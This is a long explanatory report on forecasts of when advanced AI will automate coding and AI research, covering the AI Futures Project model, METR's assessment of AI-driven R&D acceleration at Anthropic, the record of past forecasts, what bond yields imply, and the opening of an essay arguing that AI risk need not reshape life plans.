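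Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would have horizons of years to decades on software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. So an AI can pass the bottom row of the table on one type of work without being able to fully automate AI research.

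Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, uses time horizons more loosely, as one reason among several. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for such work, but it gets confused, loses track of its situation and makes things up. The horizon trend suggests that these faults are shrinking fast enough for AI to reach human level near the early end of that range. The later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028 and for the possibility that this whole view is wrong. Once AI is intelligent enough, Alexander gives a 25% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten.

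### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed current model in August 2026. It first forecasts the *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast uses three separate measures, or *anchors*: coding uplift, company revenue and time horizon.

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no help at all and 2x means that they work twice as fast. The authors assume that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. A simple version of the forecast then needs only three numbers, for which Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were:

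- uplift today: 2x
- time for uplift minus one to double: 5 months
- uplift at which the Automated Coder exists: 20x

Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028.

The first number is very uncertain. In a study by METR, AI sped up programmers by only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was an underestimate, because programmers who expected a lot of help from AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff reported a 4-times speedup on average in April 2026. But using one estimate rather than the other changes the predicted date only slightly.

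| Uplift today | Doublings to reach 20x | Wait at 5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months |

Even starting from 1.04x, where AI barely helps programmers, the model predicts that AI will replace them in under four years. The doubling time matters more, because the wait is proportional to it. Starting from 2x, the wait is 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and 42 months if it is 10 months.

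The doubling time is based on little evidence. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecast lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the model that staff used for the second survey was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably overstate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always overstate the gain by the same factor.

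That defence requires the two surveys to be comparable, but the earlier figure was the median for a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. Heavy users probably get more help than most, so the real growth may have been even faster, but two points from different groups are a weak basis for any trend. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly.

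#### The full version

The full model calculates growth from its causes instead of assuming a steady rate. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as AI improves. Faster coding speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the doubling time shrinks as the Automated Coder gets closer. The model tracks the number of human researchers and *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

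Because most of the inputs are uncertain, the authors give a range for each and run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the median date from these runs can differ a good deal from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. A reader of the August update quoted Kokotajlo's results for the uplift anchor from the model's website: a 10% chance of the Automated Coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than the date from the simple calculation, even though the full model typically requires an uplift of 32x.

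For the revenue anchor, the authors guess how much annual revenue a company would have when the Automated Coder first exists, then extend the revenue trend to estimate when that will happen. They measure general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expected growth to slow, and used five- to sevenfold a year as their estimate of the current rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The rise came largely from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI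 and becoming a larger share of the total.

The time-horizon anchor gives a third date, and each author chooses how much weight to give each anchor. Kokotajlo gave the uplift anchor about half the weight. He was struck that the three dates were nearly the same, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement probably justifies a smaller increase in confidence than that, because the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs, although Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results.

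### How the authors' dates have moved

AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's early 2032.

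By April 2026 the medians had dropped to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the drop. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

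The dates in the August update were only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast in that update, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, mainly to allow for obstacles nobody had thought of.

The group also forecasts two broader milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI that a company would keep over its entire human research staff if it had to choose. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is how the group defines AGI. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was November 2028, and he gave it a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030.

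Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same data, but their forecasts differed by more than a year. Lifland thought the biggest disagreement about coding within AI Futures Project was "a pure vibes-level difference". When Kokotajlo intuitively extended the progress of coding agents, he arrived at 2027 or perhaps 2028, while to Lifland it seemed to take longer. About what happens afterwards, they disagreed mainly over *research taste*, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo expected AI to improve at this faster. Putting Lifland's figure into Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

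All the dates since August assume that nobody slows development on purpose.

### Objections to the model

One reader of the August update doubted that uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a human programmer's work, is the right thing to measure. The reader argued that with no programmers there is nothing to multiply, however large the factor. Because the Automated Coder has to work alone, the reader wanted evidence of AIs working alone. A co-author replied under the AI Futures Project's post that AIs are gradually taking over coding, so growing uplift shows how close they are to doing all of it.

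The reader agreed that the two were linked, but pointed out that a company without programmers still needs a manager who can tell the AI what to build. The reader later decided this could move the date either way. Managers might bypass their programmers long before uplift reaches 32x, or the best programmers might reach an uplift far above 32x while no manager dares to work without them. The author's answer seems to me to justify using uplift as a rough guide, but it gives no reason to prefer 20x to 10x or 100x.

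 If the threshold were 10x, the simple calculation would give 16 months, and at 100x it would give 33.

Other readers trusted the revenue anchor least. A company can sell more AI without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders. Some of the revenue comes from trial projects or from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, and it could keep growing even if AI stopped improving. Revenue could also understate progress, which Todd considers more likely because competition from free models tends to push prices below what the AI is worth to its users.

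A broader objection is that there is no basis for assigning probabilities to an unprecedented event. When another reader asked why Kokotajlo had lowered his chance for the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%, someone replied that it had been two coin tosses before and was still two coin tosses. That is a fair criticism of the two-point change, but the model is still useful because it shows which assumptions produce an early date, and people can then test them by measurement. Its authors also treat its output as a starting point. Lifland pushed his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes in it and a possible shortage of training data.

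### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most important assumption after the Automated Coder is that AI speeds up its own development. Until recently, the evidence for this was mostly employees' self-reports. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although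 it thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

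The size of the effect also depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one treats the tests, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. Cotra, who now works at METR, was more definite, writing in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

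Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported far larger gains, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Even if that figure were accurate, research would not progress 12 times as fast, because it also needs experiments, which require computing power that AI assistance doesn't supply.

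In a staff note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used the roughly eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output to try to estimate how much researchers' work had really sped up. He treats code and everything else as inputs to research, combined using a standard formula from economics. If coding takes up a share β of researchers' time, AI multiplies the code by M, and nothing else speeds up, then research speeds up by a factor of M^β. If researchers spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code speeds up research by the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

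Others at METR disagree with Kwa. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other things, such as good ideas. If it can't, researchers who spend half their time coding could at most double their output, however fast the coding became. Kwa argues against so strict a limit because researchers would then have no use for eight times as much code. But AI has made code so easy to produce that they may be producing a lot of it for little benefit. One commenter on Kwa's argument reported being able to test many more product ideas than before, and finding good ones about as often.

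#### Other companies

For other companies, the evidence is mostly what they say about themselves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI has also put its GPT-6.2 Astra model in its "High" category for AI self-improvement.

In October 2026 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). By therandomarchivist's account, Brin described researchers and models working together on the models' next versions. Staff at Anthropic told METR something similar. METR, as quoted by thezvi, reports that AI was speeding up research there mainly by assisting people, with some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Two weeks after Brin's remark,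 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster, and that he expected a further speed-up over the next twelve months. Such remarks are weaker evidence than METR's measurements, because a company can release models more often without making more progress each year.

In November, OpenAI published data on *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Progress in pretraining is usually measured by the loss, which falls as predictions improve. In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI urged other companies to publish the same data and proposed using it to pace AI development. Such data can show whether a company's progress is speeding up, but not whether AI or human researchers found the better methods.

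### Forecasts after the METR report

METR's findings pointed to a larger early speed-up than the AI Futures Project's own model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. The forecasters had pushed their dates back in December 2025 largely because they expected less of this early acceleration, but it came sooner than in *AI 2027*.

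They responded by extending several recent trends, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the existing model's simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those futures had a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. That date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. They all settled on 2027 as the likely year, and put the probability of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward by about three years.

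An observation to which a model gave less than a 4% chance can mean that the world has changed faster than expected, that the model is wrong, or that the measurement is off. Filtering the old model addresses only the first possibility. The paper acknowledges the second and lists ways the model may have gone wrong, but reaches no firm conclusion. The measurement is uncertain too. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of that, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2x, within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year. The case for an earlier date is good, but a jump of three years based on one heavily redacted report looks too large unless much of the support comes from other evidence.

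The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He advised choosing only plans that would work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had long been more sceptical than the AI Futures Project, changed his mind the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's recent advances in mathematics.

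It is unclear how well AI performance in mathematics predicts performance in other work. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try many approaches and easily find out which one succeeded. Parts of AI research are similar, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. But large experiments are expensive, and much other work, such as managing staff or deciding which product to build, gives slow and ambiguous feedback.

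The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion on Patel's podcast, he gave 2040 as his median year for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI improving itself will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

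## How past forecasts have done and what financial markets imply

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates for very advanced AI are more than a decade apart. We can judge how far to trust forecasts like theirs by checking how earlier ones turned out. We can also look at long-term interest rates, which should be high if investors expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone before long-term bonds mature.

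### The older record

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, mostly badly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and to earlier predictions that had already failed.

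This history is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is much weaker evidence that AGI is still far off, because we would expect early false alarms no matter when AGI arrives. In surveys since 2016, the date AI researchers give for HLMI has also moved closer, instead of receding as earlier forecasts did.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters now also make predictions that anyone can check within a year. At the end of 2024, the group AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, and 421 took part. They were much like the people whose forecasts of advanced AI this report covers. According to Epoch AI, most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

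| What they forecast | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
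| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the tests, though the FrontierMath result overstates their skill. The best score was 2% until OpenAI announced, just as the survey was starting, that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to figures from the AI Futures Project, about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that announcement, so most of them could already see more than half of the rise they were predicting.

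Respondents greatly underestimated revenue. They started from an outdated figure, and the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also greatly overestimated public concern.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert knowledge.

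This group could predict test scores a year ahead but was off by a factor of two on how much customers would pay for AI. Someone choosing a degree or a career needs to know about things like customer spending more than test scores.

### A scenario and a scorecard

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions specific enough to grade. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, has graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

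In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this transition would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff pushed it back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from no longer grading its predictions of mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench one. The average also depends on how the graders group the predictions. The first grading averaged them by category and put the speed at 65%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would have raised that to 75% or more, because seven of them concerned computing power and those had mostly come true.

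The scenario's qualitative story for early 2026, in which AI takes over much of the coding, held up well. Its story for the middle of the year, in which China pulls its AI companies together into one national effort, did not hold up, because as far as the group could tell nothing like that had happened. The group said its biggest error was in forecasting public concern about AI, which was also the biggest error for many people in the 2025 survey.

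I think the grades deserve some credit, because few people make predictions this specific and then publish what they got wrong. But the grades only cover the part of the scenario before AI has sped up its own development by much. The alarming part comes later, and being roughly right about 2025 does little to confirm it.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027, which cannot be scored yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong (that freely downloadable models would fade).

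Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has made forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she checked all ten with help from two AI models.

- Two of the easier tasks were done: AI had finished a Pokémon game at roughly a child's pace and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem.
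- A third, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph request, was probably done. She was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and a coherent four-minute film looked likely by December.
- Of the harder tasks, AI had come close to writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. It had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people doubted that it could write up the results well enough. It was nowhere near planning a wedding for 100 guests.

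Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it was already close to that, and she judged that it was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. So progress was slower than in one of the fastest published scenarios but faster than Cotra had forecast, even though she already expected advanced AI much earlier than most experts did.

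### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the spring of 2026, when AI could complete programming tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, the institute asked how long the tasks it could complete at that reliability would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

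Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The panel's median therefore looks like an extension of the trend METR first found, which is about half as fast as the one it had reported more recently. The experts must also have expected a sharp slowdown afterwards, because their median year for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, while doubling every seven months from 3.1 hours would reach eight hours in early 2027.

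Another of the panel's misses is less serious than it first appears. GPT-5.2 matched the experts' 2030 forecast for hard programming problems by solving 5 out of 15. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that earlier models had each solved only one problem but had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to what AI could already solve. Still, the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, so they do seem to underestimate AI progress regularly.

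### How the forecasts themselves moved

Metaculus is a website that lets anyone forecast future events and combines their answers. Its main question about AGI has nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, shows the typical answer falling from 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024. Much of the drop came in a single year, when the expected date moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. But by February 2026 the forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, two years later than the date they had given a year before.

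The question's definition of AGI is flawed. To qualify, a system must pass a hard conversational test and a set of knowledge tests, and be able to do things like assemble a car from instructions. The robotics requirement could delay the date until long after AI has taken over desk work. But the definition doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

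AI researchers have been surprised too. In 2022 they thought AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027. In 2023 they changed their estimate to 2025, but 80,000 Hours notes that AI could arguably already do it in 2023.

Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. When a crowd revises in the same direction year after year, it has probably been reacting too little to each piece of news, so someone in 2022 could reasonably have guessed that the dates would keep getting earlier. That guess is harder to make today, because Metaculus's date and Kokotajlo's both moved later during 2025, and Kokotajlo's then moved earlier again. Swings this large show that none of these groups had a secure basis for its original number. Someone who made an irreversible choice based on Metaculus's 2021 forecast would have been acting on a date that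 its forecasters abandoned two years later.

### From test scores to AGI

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on the next year's tests than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of when HLMI will arrive. High scores can also be consistent with AGI arriving late. Lifland and Erdil disagree crucially about how much test scores reveal about progress towards AGI.

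Suppose one theory holds that AI will replace office workers soon after it masters tests like FrontierMath, and another holds that decades of work will remain. If both theories predict a FrontierMath score of 40%, a result of 40.7% supports both equally.

The tests also favour AI. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while a real AI company works with millions of lines of code. Cotra said her own milestones had a similar bias, because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and AI does best on those. She declined to raise her chances of full automation in proportion to her misses.

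Revenue is a better guide than test scores because customers pay for AI that is useful to them. It is also the measure that even enthusiasts underestimated. This is the best evidence in the record of short-range forecasts for taking early dates seriously, although selling office workers a lot of help is still far from replacing them.

### What interest rates should show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that government bond prices are worth considering because investors in those bonds can lose a great deal when they are wrong, whereas forecasters lose little.

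Their argument concerns the *real interest rate*, the return on a loan after inflation. People save because they expect to need the money later, so someone who expects to be very rich or dead in ten years has little reason to save now. If many investors held either belief, fewer people would lend, more would want to borrow, and real rates would rise. The three economists therefore prefer interest rates to share prices, which might soar if investors expected a boom and collapse if they expected extinction.

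A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, puts this into numbers:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to see it, and σ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, a common benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

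At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or bonds were badly mispriced and anyone who recognized this could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates. They estimated that any mispricing would amount to at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

People may not save less when they expect to die young, and there is almost no direct evidence on how the prospect of extinction affects saving, so the economists rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

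Real rates have risen considerably since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded at the end of March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. By 23 November it was 3.19%, and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on the American bond market. Anyone who bet at the end of 2022 that rates would rise was right, but AI may not be the reason. In November, investors were nearly certain that the US central bank would raise rates in December. Halperin says the earlier rise came mainly from the fight against inflation, and that AI companies' borrowing for data centres is probably adding to it.

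#### How much the rates rule out

To gauge how strong the evidence is, suppose there is a probability p that AI makes a bond worthless to its owner before it pays out, because everyone is dead or nobody needs money any more. Buyers will then pay 1 − p times the usual price. For a bond that makes a single payment after h years, the lower price raises the yearly return by about −ln(1 − p)/h.

| Chance that the payout is worthless | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
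|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors saw a 50% chance of advanced AI within ten years, today's ten-year rate of about 2.8% would have to be about −4% without that expectation, which is hard to believe. A 10% chance would add only about one percentage point to the rate, and real rates often move by more than that for ordinary reasons.

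Expecting AGI soon is also different from expecting money to become useless soon. The safety leaders' median chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years and made bonds worthless, it would add 2.9 percentage points to the ten-year rate, so the rate without AI would be about zero. That is plausible, since the actual ten-year rate was below −1% as recently as March 2022. But today's rates are much too low for someone who also thinks the good outcomes would bring explosive growth within ten years. Bond prices are therefore evidence against AGI that arrives soon and transforms the economy at once, but they provide almost no evidence about AGI that arrives soon and takes 20 years to change how people live.

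### How bonds react to new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, looked directly for the effect of AI news on markets. In the latest version, from July 2026, they track US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They sort the dates by whether Metaculus's AGI forecast moved earlier or later around the release.

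Long-term yields fell by an average of about a tenth of a percentage point around model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. Almost all of the drop came around the 17 releases after which Metaculus's forecast date moved earlier. Under the simple theory, yields should instead rise when a model turns out better than expected.

The statistical evidence is moderate. Over a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days either side the figure is 13%, and a stricter method gives 8% and 15%. More than half the dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Thirty lasting drops of a tenth of a percentage point would also add up to three points, yet long-term yields rose over the same years. Either the effect fades after a few weeks or other forces outweighed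 it.

In the simplest model, the average release led investors to expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of extinction or of unlimited plenty. Neither is what one would expect good AI news to do. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations without trying to choose between them. AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they get and buy safe bonds with it. Or a richer economy may make the government's debts easier to repay, which makes its bonds safer. The result suggests that investors are responding to something, but it makes it harder to know which direction of market movement would show what they expect from AI.

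### Why low rates might mislead

Two other models from 2026 suggest that investors could expect a great deal from AI without driving interest rates up much. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from what companies are spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested about $380 billion in 2025 and planned roughly twice that for 2026. AI has to become much more productive to justify that spending, and the model implies long-run growth of about 7% a year. Yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the future in the model is very uncertain as well as rich, and uncertainty leads people to put money into safe assets as a precaution. However, the companies may simply be spending too much.

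In the other model, from a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The rate falls because the benefits go mainly to people who own shares, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality but thought it would matter less, because the people with the most money have the most influence on prices and growth of 30% a year could hardly leave out most of the population.

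*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* raises a different objection, that AI might create things so desirable that money stays valuable even to the very rich. If savings could one day buy an extra 50 years of healthy life, people who expected to be rich would still have a reason to save. One economist replied in the comments that most investors probably still expect extra money to matter less to them as they get richer. That seems right to me, so the objection weakens the evidence from low rates but doesn't make it worthless.

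Investors may also be wrong. In February 2026, a fictional memo dated 2028 spread widely online, and share prices fell at about the same time. The memo described AI destroying office jobs and consumer spending collapsing. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. If the memo did cause the fall, the episode is at least as much evidence that investors had not been looking far ahead, because the memo contained no new facts. Investors who had already thought the matter through would have had no reason to sell.

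Investors with better forecasts also can't easily correct the price. A bet on rising rates pays off only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. If they recognize the risk of extinction only at the end, an investor who correctly predicted it gets no useful profit. An investor who correctly predicts when a boom will come may still lose money for years beforehand.

Even if the bond market were perfectly efficient, interest rates would be little help to a student deciding whether to train as a translator or an accountant. Halperin says that growth of 5% a year, which would be very high by American standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. AI could put many people out of work in an economy growing at that speed.

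## The argument that AI risk should not reshape a life

Someone can expect AGI soon and still doubt that it should change how anyone lives. A writer using the name Justis argued this in *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*. He published the essay on 22 July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It had little influence. On the forum's *AI risk skepticism* page, which lists doubts about AI catastrophe, it has 22 points and four comments, while another sceptical essay has 442 points. But Justis edits AI safety research for a living, so it would be hard to accuse him of ignoring the subject, and his reasoning is common.

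### The essay

Justis starts with young people who hesitate to have children because of climate change. He considers climate change serious but very unlikely to end the world, and thinks a mood of doom makes people plan badly. He sees the same mood among people who worry about AI.

His first reason for caution is that gloom spreads easily. Even before the pandemic, people on his social media feeds said every year that it was the worst yet. Someone who uses "we're all doomed" as shorthand for a more complicated belief may end up believing the shorthand.

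He then turns to forecasting, drawing on the experience of charity evaluators. Programmes that sounded certain to work have failed, and others worked in one place but not in another. Even carefully designed trials often give different results when repeated. If it is this hard to tell which health charity is best, he reasons, people should heavily discount forecasts about technology decades from now.

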